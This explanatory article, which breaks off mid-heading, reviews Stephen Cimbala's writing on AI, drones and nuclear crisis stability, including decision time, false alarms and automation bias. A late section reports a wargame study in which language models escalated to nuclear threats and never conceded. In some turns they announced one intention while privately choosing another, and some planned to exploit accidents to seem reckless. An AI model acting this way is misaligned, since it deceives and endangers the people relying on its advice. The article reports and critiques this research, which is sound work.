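# Stephen Cimbala on artificial intelligence, autonomy and nuclear strategic stability

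## Who is Stephen Cimbala, and what has he written about AI and nuclear weapons?

Stephen J. Cimbala is an American political scientist who studies nuclear deterrence, arms control and the command of nuclear forces. He is Distinguished Professor of Political Science at Penn State Brandywine and a senior fellow at the National Institute for Deterrence Studies (NIDS), which publishes the online magazine Global Security Review. He has written about nuclear command since at least 1984. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a small part of that work, mostly in short essays since about 2020, but it bears on a recurring concern in his writing on crises about whether leaders will have enough information and time to avoid a nuclear war that neither side wants.

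Cimbala took his first degree, in journalism, at Penn State in 1965. He earned a doctorate in political science from the University of Wisconsin, Madison, in 1969, according to the biography attached to Lowther and Cimbala's *Future Technology and Nuclear Deterrence*. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a military research centre in Germany that serves NATO, says he has also consulted for US government agencies and defence contractors. Much of his work on technology has appeared in journals that the American armed forces publish for their officers.

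Cimbala sees a role for both nuclear weapons and diplomacy. In 2017 he co-edited *Defending the Arsenal: Why America's Nuclear Modernization Still Matters*, and Just Security lists a later book, *The United States, Russia and Nuclear Peace* (2020). In an April 2026 essay for Global Security Review, he argued that arms control still matters, partly because agreements reduce the incentive for pre-emption, which means striking first in the belief that the enemy is about to strike.

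### The ideas he works with

Strategic stability, the central term, is a condition in which nuclear rivals have little incentive to strike first, or to race for arms that would make a first strike attractive. According to the *Texas National Security Review* (2025), Francis J. Gavin, a historian of nuclear strategy, argues that writers often use the term without defining it. First-strike stability, the part that concerns a crisis, holds when neither side thinks it would do better by striking first.

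Strategic stability usually depends on second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces and command links that can survive an attack and retaliate. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Cyber*, Cimbala (2014) modelled a nuclear exchange in which the United States and Russia each started with 1,550 deployed warheads, the limit under the New START arms treaty, and counted how many each side could still deliver after absorbing a first strike. The number depended on whether forces were already on crisis alert and whether they launched on warning of an attack or waited until after it to retaliate.

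| State of the forces attacked | US warheads left to retaliate | Russian warheads left to retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis alert, launch on warning | 700 | 527 |
| Crisis alert, ride out the attack | 584 | 439 |
| Everyday alert, launch on warning | 467 | 351 |
| Everyday alert, ride out the attack | 350 | 263 |

Even in the worst case, hundreds of warheads survive, so an attacker could not expect to escape retaliation. But a country that is caught on everyday alert and waits keeps only half the warheads it would have kept by going on alert and launching on warning, so it matters a great deal whether the warning is right.

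Deterrence can work by punishment, which threatens an attacker with unacceptable retaliation, or by denial, which convinces the attacker that the attack would fail. In 2014 Cimbala judged denial less credible than punishment for nuclear weapons, but noted that better missile defences might change this. He saw cyber war differently, because a robust defence can frustrate an intruder.

The two forms can also work against each other, because a defence that gives one country denial reduces the other country's power to punish. Cimbala's model included defences that stop 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the retaliating warheads. At 80 per cent, Russia's worst case of 263 warheads falls to about 53. Lowther and Cimbala (2024) recall in *The Evolving Context for Deterrence* that Soviet leaders feared the United States might strike first and then rely on its missile defences to be safe from the counter-attack.

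### The command chain, and where AI could enter it

Nuclear weapons that survive an attack are no use without an order. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the people, sensors, networks and procedures that detect an attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. First, satellites and radars pick up what looks like a missile launch. Analysts and their computers work out whether it is real, how big it is and where it is heading. A leader then decides what to do, with whatever advice there is time for. The order goes to the crews of submarines, bombers and missile silos, who check that it is genuine before acting on it.

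AI could enter at any of these points, and Cimbala's essays touch on most of them:

- For sensing, drones could watch an adversary continuously and strengthen early warning. Cimbala and Lowther describe this use in *The Role of Drones in Nuclear Deterrence*, which Global Security Review published in September 2025.
- For assessment, software could sort the signals and judge whether they amount to an attack. Lowther and Cimbala thought that defending weapons in space would almost certainly require handing some of this work to the information systems themselves.
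- For the leader's decision, AI could speed up the preparation of choices. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that US Air Force and Space Force officials hope for this, and also for help in getting orders through quickly and securely.
- For the forces, drones could relay commands after the loss of satellites, or find and attack targets with little human involvement. Cimbala and Lowther raise both possibilities.

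*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also points to more routine uses in predictive maintenance and operational planning, where mistakes would usually be easier to catch than in attack warning.

The most important distinction here is between decision support and autonomous action. Decision support software sorts information, assesses threats or proposes options for a human who decides. An autonomous system selects and carries out an action itself. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* makes a related distinction between AI within nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and autonomous nuclear-weapon systems. The second category covers the weapon or the vehicle that carries it, so a country could automate one category without the other.

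The American officials whom The War Zone quotes accept AI in nuclear command with a human either "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they rule out a machine alone deciding to use nuclear weapons. A human in the loop must decide on a given action before the system can take it, while a human on the loop supervises the system as it proceeds and may step in.

Decision support can do harm even when a person gives the order, because a program that classifies radar tracks shapes what the leader sees, and the leader may have no time to check its output.

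### The writings, from 1984 to 2026

Cimbala's interest in AI predates the current technology by decades. After a 1984 article on strategic command and control, he edited *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (Lexington Books, 1987). In the 1980s, "artificial intelligence" often meant expert systems, programs that applied rules written by hand, and few people outside research had used one. The book shows that he already saw AI as a security question, but because it is an edited collection, it is weaker evidence of what he expected from AI.

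His later articles turned to computer networks. In the 2014 article, he asked how nuclear deterrence and cyber war can coexist, and whether the United States and Russia could safely cut their deployed warheads from 1,550 to about 1,000. The article is not about AI, but one of its arguments also applies to it. Cimbala wrote that the huge arsenals of the Cold War had an advantage, because with so many weapons in reserve, fairly simple warning and command systems were good enough. Smaller forces leave less room for error at a time when attackers have much better tools for corrupting information. So an arms cut that looks stabilising might make a country more dependent on its networks and more nervous about them.

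In *Nuclear Deterrence in Cyber-ia*, Cimbala complained that deterrence theorists and policymakers were racing to keep up with a cyber-driven world. In 2017 he warned that attacks on command systems might lead to a mistaken launch through false warnings, misread data or panic about a possible blackout.

*Nuclear-Crisis Management and Cyber War* (Cimbala, 2022) is the fullest of these pieces on crises. It examines how information warfare would affect two governments trying to back away from a nuclear confrontation. Cimbala sets out four requirements for success: clear communication, relief from time pressure, a face-saving way out for each side, and an accurate view of the other side's intentions and capabilities. He argues that cyber attacks could damage all four. He lists AI, along with databases and image recognition, among the tools that supply intelligence during a crisis, and he worries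 about what happens when leaders stop trusting such tools. That worry would apply to a modern AI system with little change.

The longest discussion of AI is in the essay he wrote with Adam Lowther in about 2020 for an Air University publication. Lowther, the first author, is a political scientist who then taught at the US Army's School of Advanced Military Studies and is now NIDS's vice president of research. A year earlier, Lowther had co-written an article arguing that America needs a "dead hand", an automated system for nuclear response. Cimbala and Lowther start from the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy, a 2014 effort to regain a technological lead over rivals, and ask what the new technologies would mean for nuclear forces and NC3.

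Lowther and Cimbala discuss AI alongside hypersonic weapons, quantum computing and several other technologies. They still give AI substantial passages, on missile defence, its appeal to autocrats and the security of command networks. They predict that future warning and response systems will depend more on AI than past ones did, though they rightly call their discussion speculative.

Lowther and Cimbala's October 2024 essay for JAPCC's journal has much less about AI. It lists eight challenges that make deterrence harder for NATO, from cyber attack to domestic politics. AI is not one of the eight, but it comes up in the discussion of drones, where they expect pilotless machines that roam the battlefield looking for preprogrammed targets. They write that it is too early to tell whether creative new uses of drones will strengthen or weaken deterrence.

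Early in 2025 Cimbala published his own essay on that question, *Nuclear Deterrence and Drones*, in Global Security Review. Most of it concerns drones and their growing autonomy. Only two paragraphs deal directly with AI, but they contain his most distinctive claim about it, that AI will favour deterrence by denial over deterrence by punishment. This is a change of emphasis from 2014, when he rated denial the weaker basis for nuclear deterrence. The same paragraphs link the speed of AI-assisted attack to pressure for pre-emption.

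The September 2025 essay with Lowther covers similar topics but discusses AI-enabled drones at greater length. It examines which uses of drones would stabilize or destabilize a nuclear rivalry, and it recommends keeping critical decisions about nuclear weapons under human control. Cimbala's most recent contribution under his own name is a few sentences in *Nuclear Deterrence and the Midterm Elections*, from August 2026. That essay discusses which nuclear issues American candidates should be debating, and it treats AI mainly as a means of deception, such as faked footage of political leaders.

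Cimbala is a scholar of nuclear strategy who has added AI to an existing account of that subject, rather than a specialist in the technology. Other recent essays of his don't discuss AI at all. Global Security Review published two of these, one in July 2025 on the American strikes against Iran's enrichment sites the previous month, and one in January 2026 on the Soviet theory of Deep Battle.

Cimbala argues from historical crises, military doctrine and the work of other strategists. In the 2022 article, for example, he uses the mobilisation timetables of July 1914 to illustrate how plans can rush leaders into war, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to illustrate a face-saving exit. The essays on drones rely mostly on imagined scenarios, with the war in Ukraine as the main real case.

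The 2014 model is the most quantitative work here, but it models warheads, and its results depend on force size, alert level, launch policy and the quality of defences. Cimbala deals with corrupted warning networks through argument rather than calculation, and he reports no experiments with AI systems or the people who would use them. There are no past nuclear wars between AI-equipped states to study, but his method can still only show how a danger might arise, not estimate how likely it is. Cimbala and Lowther themselves describe the risks they list for drones as possibilities, not certainties.

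## Why does he think AI could push leaders towards striking first?

Cimbala's argument is about time. He thinks AI could speed up attacks on a country's warning and command systems so much that its leaders no longer dare to wait for the first blow, and strike first instead. The fullest version takes up two paragraphs of his early-2025 essay on drones for Global Security Review, and it goes roughly like this:

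1. Countries will have to manage deterrence and war quickly across land, sea, air, space, cyberspace and the "information or knowledge domain".
2. The knowledge domain wraps around all the others. Cimbala calls it the "gnostic center" (*gnosis* is Greek for knowledge), because it connects the other domains and sets priorities among them, so that a country responds correctly to a threat.
3. An enemy using AI could attack this centre so fast that only AI-assisted defences could react in time.
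4. A country under such an attack may not be able to absorb the first blow and then retaliate. It has to stop the attack or limit the damage, so deterrence by denial gains ground on deterrence by punishment.
5. Hypersonic weapons are speeding up physical attacks as well. Leaders who fear a nuclear first strike may therefore choose pre-emption over retaliation.

He doesn't list the parts of the gnostic center, but the warning sensors and command links of NC3 must be among them.

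Parts of this argument appeared earlier in his work with Adam Lowther. In about 2020, Lowther and Cimbala wrote that the "cyber-pacing" of information would put more strain on nuclear warning and response systems, which already stand ready to retaliate within minutes. By 2024, they were more worried about the speed of missiles than the speed of data. Citing Lowther's earlier "dead hand" article, they described an "attack time compression challenge" in which leaders might have only a few minutes between detecting a launch and the arrival of the warheads. The 2025 essay combines both concerns and adds AI-assisted attacks on the networks.

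Other strategists have similar worries. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) argue that emerging technologies may achieve effects that once required nuclear weapons, which creates incentives for pre-emption. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2026) says AI and hypersonic weapons are compressing the time leaders have to decide.

Cimbala already thought in 2014 that denial was useful in cyber war, so the shift from punishment to denial is smaller than it first looks. One reading of the 2025 essay is that nuclear forces now depend so heavily on networks that the logic of cyber defence applies to them too.

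But denial and pre-emption are very different outcomes, and Cimbala doesn't explain when to expect each. If AI-assisted defences protect the command network, leaders can wait and have less reason to strike first. Pre-emption becomes tempting when the defences are losing. So the argument holds only if AI helps attackers more than defenders. The 2025 essay offers no evidence for that, although Lowther and Cimbala predicted in about 2020 that cyber defences would improve while attackers kept the initiative.

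### How many minutes does a president have?

The US Congressional Research Service puts the flight time of a long-range missile from Russia at about 30 minutes. A missile from a submarine near the American coast might take half that. Launching a response would use some of this time. A 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president decided to launch. According to *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* (2017), a post from the Union of Concerned Scientists, the president may get less than a minute of briefing and fewer than ten minutes to decide.

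Subtracting seven, one and ten minutes from 30 leaves about 12 for detecting the missiles, checking that the attack is real and reaching the president. The table uses the same 12 minutes for the submarine launch, then changes one thing at a time. The halved assessment and the five lost minutes are invented figures that illustrate how each change would work.

| Minutes | Missile from Russia | Missile from a nearby submarine |
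|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 |
| Detection and assessment | 12 | 12 |
| Briefing | 1 | 1 |
| Order, launch and climb | 7 | 7 |
| Left for the decision | 10 | None (5 short) |
| Left if AI halves detection and assessment | 16 | 1 |
| Left if the attack gives 5 minutes' less warning | 5 | None (10 short) |

In the submarine case, the president would have to give the order eight minutes after the enemy's launch, four minutes before the assessment is complete. Officers would therefore rush the assessment and be more likely to make mistakes.

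These figures are generous for the missile from Russia. Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, calculates that the president would have two or three minutes at best to weigh the options. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gives 18 to 28 minutes, but that includes detection, briefing and everything else before the launch procedure.

If both changes happen together, the president facing a missile from Russia has 11 minutes, one more than at the start. So faster attacks do not necessarily mean less time to decide. That depends on how much time AI saves in assessment and whether the president gets to use it for the decision, since a government could just as easily use it to launch sooner.

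AI also doesn't make missiles fly faster. It could help an enemy blind sensors, which would delay detection, or corrupt their data, so that officers take longer to decide whether to believe it. Either would lengthen the 12 minutes in the table that AI might otherwise shorten.

Hypersonic weapons are the physical cause of the shorter decision time. They travel at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre, and the think tank CSBA notes that their flight paths make them hard to detect. Ordinary long-range ballistic missiles also reach hypersonic speeds. The main difference is that hypersonic weapons fly lower, so ground-based radars detect them later, as Air University explained in 2022.

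Late radar detection also makes false alarms harder to rule out. In *On the Precipice*, Peter Hays (2026) explains that the American warning system relies on independent sources to confirm an attack. A satellite would probably still detect the heat from the rocket that launches a hypersonic glider, but radar confirmation might come too late to be of much use.

Air University cautioned that this matters only if hypersonic weapons perform as advertised, which was doubtful in 2022. Hays reports that Russia has since used them in Ukraine. Lowther and Cimbala think the shortage of time is worst in Europe, because Russian bases are close.

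### Could a country wait and retaliate later?

The table assumes that the president wants to launch land-based missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them. But most US nuclear weapons are on submarines at sea, where those warheads cannot reach them. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* therefore treats quick launch as unnecessary for deterrence.

In 2024, Lowther and Cimbala wrote that a secure second-strike capability may be the only viable answer to hypersonic weapons. A country that has one can absorb the first strike, find out whether it was nuclear or conventional, and respond accordingly. Months later, however, Cimbala wrote in Global Security Review that absorbing the first strike and then retaliating may not be possible.

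The two texts are compatible if the first is advice about what forces to build and the second is a warning about countries that haven't built them. The 2024 article supports this reading by warning that a leader with a small, vulnerable arsenal may feel a need to "use it or lose it", though it adds that NATO's collective decision-making makes pre-emptive use of its nuclear-capable aircraft highly unlikely. But the 2025 essay doesn't mention submarines or limit its claim to countries with vulnerable forces. The claim is too strong as a general one about the United States and Russia, because each kept hundreds of warheads after a first strike even in the worst case of Cimbala's 2014 model.

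Striking first would also have to leave the attacker better off, and between large nuclear powers it probably wouldn't. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study required by Congress, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) judged that the United States could not be confident of destroying Russia's or China's nuclear forces, and that the costs and risks of a large strike against them would most likely outweigh the benefits. They thought an attempt to disarm North Korea was more plausible. Cimbala's argument is therefore most convincing where one side's arsenal is small and exposed.

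The best reply on Cimbala's behalf is that the submarines may survive an attack that destroys the means of giving them orders. Chambers and colleagues say that losing contact with the forces could create time pressure in a large-scale attack. In about 2020, Lowther and Cimbala described the American command system as increasingly vulnerable to Russian attack. An AI-assisted strike on the gnostic center would target this weakness, and a president who expected to lose contact within minutes would have a reason to act at once.

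There are ways to reduce that danger. Hays describes aircraft that trail long antennas and transmit very low frequency signals, which submarines can receive underwater. In Britain, the prime minister writes "letters of last resort" that tell submarine captains what to do if they lose all contact. Hays knows of no public evidence that American submarines carry similar orders.

Retired admiral James Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, proposed giving the president an option called "decide under attack". The president would order a retaliation to begin a few hours later, using submarines, bombers already in the air and any surviving land-based missiles. The president could cancel the order if the warning proved false, but the forces would carry it out if an attack killed the president.

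This would remove much of the pressure that worries Cimbala, because the president could give the order before losing contact and still have time to find out whether the warning was real. Winnefeld accepts that it could go wrong if a false warning led to a launch order that the president then couldn't cancel, but he considers this extremely unlikely. AI-assisted attacks make it somewhat more likely, since one intruder could both create the false warning and block the cancellation.

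Leaders might be unwilling to wait even if their forces and links are secure. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that riding out an attack gives the president more time and lowers the risk of retaliating against a false alarm, but that any nuclear detonation on American territory would be catastrophic. Cimbala is more convincing when he writes about frightened leaders than when he suggests that they may have no alternative.

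### What AI and drones could do for the defender

AI could also ease the pressure. Hays argues that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and more certain, leaving time for longer discussions among more people. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect AI to reduce false alarms and confirm real threats faster by combining data from different sensors. If they are right, AI would give a president more time to decide by shortening the assessment without making it less reliable.

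Chambers and colleagues recommend looking for signs of an attack before the enemy launches anything, so that leaders can start weighing their options hours or days ahead. They based their conclusions, many of which they describe as subjective, on 33 interviews, a workshop and two table-top exercises. Earlier warning gives a government more time to think, but also a chance to strike first. Chambers and colleagues say the United States might consider striking an adversary's nuclear forces if it had warning that the adversary was about to use them.

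Cimbala's Global Security Review essay includes several stabilising uses for drones, which would make it safer for leaders to wait rather than strike first. Drones could give early warning and help a country keep the means to retaliate after a first strike. Swarms could defeat attacking drones, and drones might eventually intercept ballistic missiles in flight or defend the satellites that provide warning and communications. Cimbala also imagines drones operating from spaceports on the Moon, which is a more distant prospect.

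Drones could also make waiting more dangerous. In the essay, Cimbala describes them as well suited to surprise attacks on missile silos and command posts because they are cheap, fairly fast and hard to detect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns of a related danger, that AI could find or track another country's nuclear forces and so undermine confidence in its second strike. The case for riding out an attack depends mainly on submarines staying hidden, so if AI could reliably locate them, that would strengthen Cimbala's conclusion far more than the loss of a few minutes' warning.

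Missile defence has a similar problem. Around 2020, Lowther and Cimbala noted that an attacker can overwhelm existing defences by sending more missiles and warheads. They suggested that hundreds of AI-enabled drones, which 3D printing could help produce, might instead attack missiles in the boost phase, while their rockets are still firing.

Like any effective missile defence, the drones would weaken the rival's ability to retaliate. Lowther and Cimbala recall that American defences around missile fields would have forced Soviet planners to send four missiles at each target instead of two to keep a similar chance of success. A rival could likewise respond to AI-assisted defences by building more weapons, or it could plan to fire earlier in a crisis. The drones would make the second response more likely because they would have to operate in or near the rival's airspace, and Lowther and Cimbala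 envisage them choosing and attacking its nuclear systems on their own.

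## How could machines mislead leaders or alarm an adversary?

Cimbala describes three ways machines could help start a nuclear war that nobody planned. An adversary could misread what a machine is doing, the machine could be wrong or deceived, and leaders could trust it too much. All three would be more likely in a crisis, when leaders have little time to decide.

### When an adversary misreads a machine

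In his 2025 essay for Global Security Review, Cimbala warns that an adversary might mistake a reconnaissance drone for the start of a larger attack and respond with a pre-emptive nuclear strike. This would be inadvertent escalation, in which an act makes a conflict more violent because it affects the adversary in a way nobody intended. Cimbala thinks greater autonomy makes drones easier to misread, but he doesn't explain why. The most likely reason is that an adversary who sees an autonomous drone turn towards a missile field can't tell whether a commander ordered the turn or the software initiated it.

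Because drones are hard to detect, one may go unnoticed and cause no alarm, but it may also first appear on a screen when it is already close to a command post, which looks much worse than a drone that radar has followed from the border. A government can also shoot down a drone without killing anyone, which gives it a response well short of war. Cimbala doesn't discuss this option, and his scenario is only plausible if the government already expects an attack.

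In his 2022 article on crisis management, Cimbala argues that warning and intelligence networks get used to the routine behaviour of other countries' forces, so they may misinterpret a sudden alert or an unusual deployment. Machine learning could make this worse, because a program trained on years of peacetime data will have very few examples of crises to learn from.

A satellite malfunction could cause the same kind of mistake. Lowther and Cimbala quote Rebecca Slayton, who has written a history of computing and missile defence, on how Russian or Chinese leaders might react if they unexpectedly lost a surveillance signal. Satellites occasionally malfunction, but the leaders might fear that the United States had destroyed this one to prepare for an attack. American missile defences make that fear easier to believe, even if they can't hit satellites. Lowther and Cimbala think AI might one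 day help to put interceptors in orbit, which would make the fear more reasonable. The lost satellite might also have been the best way of checking whether American forces were preparing to attack.

### Errors and deception

Lowther and Cimbala take their examples of misled machines from air defence. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down British and American aircraft. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed the algorithms meant to tell friends from enemies. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe two Patriot accidents that killed three people. They also blame human failures, including an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings, so overreliance on the machine was part of the problem.

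In September 2007 Israel bombed a nuclear site that Syria was building at al Kibar. According to Lowther and Cimbala, Israel broke into the Syrian military's computer networks instead of destroying its air defences, and put false images on the radar screens so that the operators saw nothing threatening.

Neither case involved nuclear weapons or modern AI, so they are evidence about automated defences in general. The Patriot system raised false alarms, while the Syrian system missed a real attack. Cimbala argued in 2022 that short decision times make both errors more likely in nuclear warning. (He calls a missed attack a type I error and a false alarm a type II error, which reverses the usual statistical convention.) In a nuclear crisis, leaders who know that an enemy can fake a quiet radar screen, as in the Syrian case, have less reason to feel reassured by one.

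Deception can also target leaders directly. Lowther and Cimbala discuss reflexive control, a Soviet theory about influencing an opponent's decisions by shaping what the opponent believes. The deceiver leaves the opponent's networks running and uses propaganda, disinformation and covert action to make its leaders uncertain about what the deceiver intends and can do. Cyber attacks may help, but they aren't essential. Lowther and Cimbala think Vladimir Putin practised something similar against Western leaders and media early in the 2014 annexation of Crimea.

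AI makes this sort of deception easier. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, expects adversaries to use faked statements by political and military leaders, or tailored disinformation that distorts the signs of a coming attack. He also warns that leaders may not know that AI has shaped their information, because much of it comes from conventional sensors and intelligence systems outside NC3. A deceiver could therefore influence a nuclear decision without breaking into NC3.

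Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, report that during the May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media, along with fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields. They cite no commander who acted on the fakes. They argue that even a fake that isn't believable can be dangerous if it creates enough doubt to make caution look weak.

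Reflexive control is especially risky in a nuclear crisis because the deceiver can't be sure what the deceived leaders will do. A false picture meant to make them back down could frighten them into striking first.

### Why most alarms could be false

Even a very accurate detector can give mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning system makes one judgement a day, detects 99% of real attacks, and gives a false alarm on one in every 1,000 attack-free days. If a real attack comes once in a century, or about 36,500 days, the system will produce about 36 or 37 false alarms in that time and, almost certainly, one real one. About 97% of its alarms will be false, even though it is right on 99.9% of days.

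The answer changes a great deal with the circumstances:

| Situation (invented figures) | Chance of an attack that day | Chance of a false alarm | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 in 36,500 | 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| Ordinary day, two independent detectors must agree | 1 in 36,500 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 96% |
| Severe crisis | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| Severe crisis, detector less reliable | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 50% |

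The second row shows why a second detector is valuable, but the two detectors must be independent. If the same AI software interprets the data from both, a single fault could set off both alarms, and most of the benefit would be lost.

The last row is closest to Cimbala's concern. In the 2022 article he quotes Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, who argued that the error rates of warning systems rise in a crisis. A crisis is also when leaders have most reason to believe an alarm.

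The best-known false alarm came in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided the report was wrong. The system's satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. According to the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than a few missiles. Nazir and Imtiaz add that he understood how the satellite system worked and knew it could fail.

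Nazir and Imtiaz contrast this with an official who receives an AI system's estimate that a launch is 94% probable and cannot reconstruct the reasoning behind it. That figure means little unless the official knows whether the system accounted for how rare attacks are. In the first row of the table, an official who read "99% accurate" as "99% likely to be real" would be wrong by a factor of more than 30.

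### Autocrats and "dangerous optimism"

Lowther and Cimbala warn that AI and robotics could create "dangerous optimism" about how far impulsive decisions can override standard procedures and institutional safeguards. Leaders might then use nuclear weapons first without properly understanding how to double-check their warning systems for "false positives".

Lowther and Cimbala make this argument mainly about autocrats, whose greatest fear is losing power. Military robots would let an autocrat direct force around the country from a palace or command post. They quote a 2016 article by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, who argued that AI could reduce the number of troops an autocrat needs. Horowitz thought automation would be particularly attractive to autocrats because they see people as a weakness.

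The step from there to nuclear weapons is the weak part of the argument. Horowitz's point is about needing fewer soldiers, and Lowther and Cimbala say only that the same technology "might" encourage bad nuclear procedures. An autocrat who distrusts generals could also distrust the engineers who write the software, or fear that a foreign power has hacked it. Automation also appeals to some people in democracies, as Lowther's "dead hand" proposal for the United States shows.

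Petrov's case suggests a stronger version of this argument. The safeguard that worked in 1983 was a lieutenant colonel in an autocracy, far below the leadership, who was willing to doubt a computer. A ruler who used AI to receive warnings directly would remove people like him from the process. Cimbala's 2022 article also supports this, noting that political leaders may not know why standing orders exist or the consequences of changing them suddenly. An autocrat who had a fast machine that reported high confidence, and few people who dared to object, would be more likely to change those orders without understanding the consequences.

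### Do people trust machines too much?

Cimbala's concern about "dangerous optimism" overlaps with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence or one's own judgement should raise doubt. Neither the article with Lowther nor the 2025 drone essay uses the term "automation bias", and "dangerous optimism" also covers leaders who feel so much in control that they improvise.

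Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how readily people follow AI advice in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds they did ten timed ones, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most of the timed rounds, they received a recommendation after answering and could change their answer. The recommendation supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either well tested or still in testing. It was randomly right or wrong.

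How often people changed their answers after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI and how much they had used it. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that those with the least background changed their answers 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The figures show how persuasive the advice was, but they don't show how often it misled people, because changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong.

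In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured the mistakes directly. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They counted only the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all these rounds, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

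Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45% of the trials. Kahn and colleagues caution that some of these people may have been confident in their first answer. Still, rejecting correct advice can be disastrous. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after overriding a combat system that had correctly identified it as civilian.

For nuclear warning, the less common mistake, believing a false warning, is probably the more dangerous one because it could start a war. A country with submarines at sea can disbelieve a real warning and still retaliate later. The cadets' results are therefore encouraging, though it isn't clear what explains them. Kahn and colleagues suggest military training and education about AI, but accept that they can't prove it. In their statistical model, background in AI made no significant difference to how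 often people followed wrong advice.

The experiments also leave out the Syrian kind of error, in which people fail to act because the machine reports nothing. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found more automation bias when a system is consistently accurate. Warning officers may spend years watching a system that correctly reports no attack, which could lead them to trust it even when it misses one.

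### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

AI advice about what to do next could also mislead leaders. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) describes a test of three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in 21 simulated crises. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Both sides made nuclear threats in 95% of the games, and at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% as well. Threats of full-scale nuclear attack occurred in 76%.

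On every turn in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), each model predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model ever chose any of the eight that involved a concession.

The simulation also included accidents, which bear directly on Cimbala's fear of misreading. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15% chance of turning into something more extreme, and the opponent saw only the result. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Some models planned to exploit their own accidents instead of trying to explain them, for example by appearing reckless to intimidate the other side. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because the accident rule escalated a less extreme action that GPT-5.2 had chosen. However, Payne set the accident rate,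 so the result doesn't show how common such accidents would be in reality.

GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games and much more aggressive when there was a deadline. The deadline was a known final turn, after which a losing model could not recover. It didn't give the models less time to think, so the result is not direct support for Cimbala's argument about time pressure.

The rules probably explain some of the escalation too. The side that escalated further in a turn gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings, and newer models have since replaced the three he tested. Nazir and Imtiaz overstate this research when they write that it "proved" that AI systems don't observe the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

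In *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missiles, but that militaries already use such models to advise human strategists. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise argues that AI mainly affects how people think about escalation.

No one knows how much a model's advice would influence real command staff. Payne's games had no human decision-makers, and the aircraft experiments tested members of the public and cadets who faced no real danger. The cadets could also compare the advice with a picture of the aircraft. An officer who receives an AI assessment of a missile launch may have nothing comparable to check it against, so the low error rate at West Point might not apply.

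## Should a human always decide on launch, and how do other scholars differ from him?

Cimbala thinks people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but his own essay on drones, published in Global Security Review in early 2025, only implies it. He called delegating decisions to machines "highly controversial" in a nuclear context, which describes a disagreement without taking a side. He warned that an error in an autonomous drone's algorithm could trigger a nuclear response. He also wanted leaders to have enough time to discuss the alternatives with their advisers before deciding for or against nuclear war, which assumes that the decision is theirs.

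In a September 2025 essay, Cimbala and Adam Lowther explicitly recommend keeping critical decisions about nuclear weapons under human control. Lowther's support is surprising because he had argued for an automated nuclear response in 2019 and again in 2024.

### Lowther's "dead hand"

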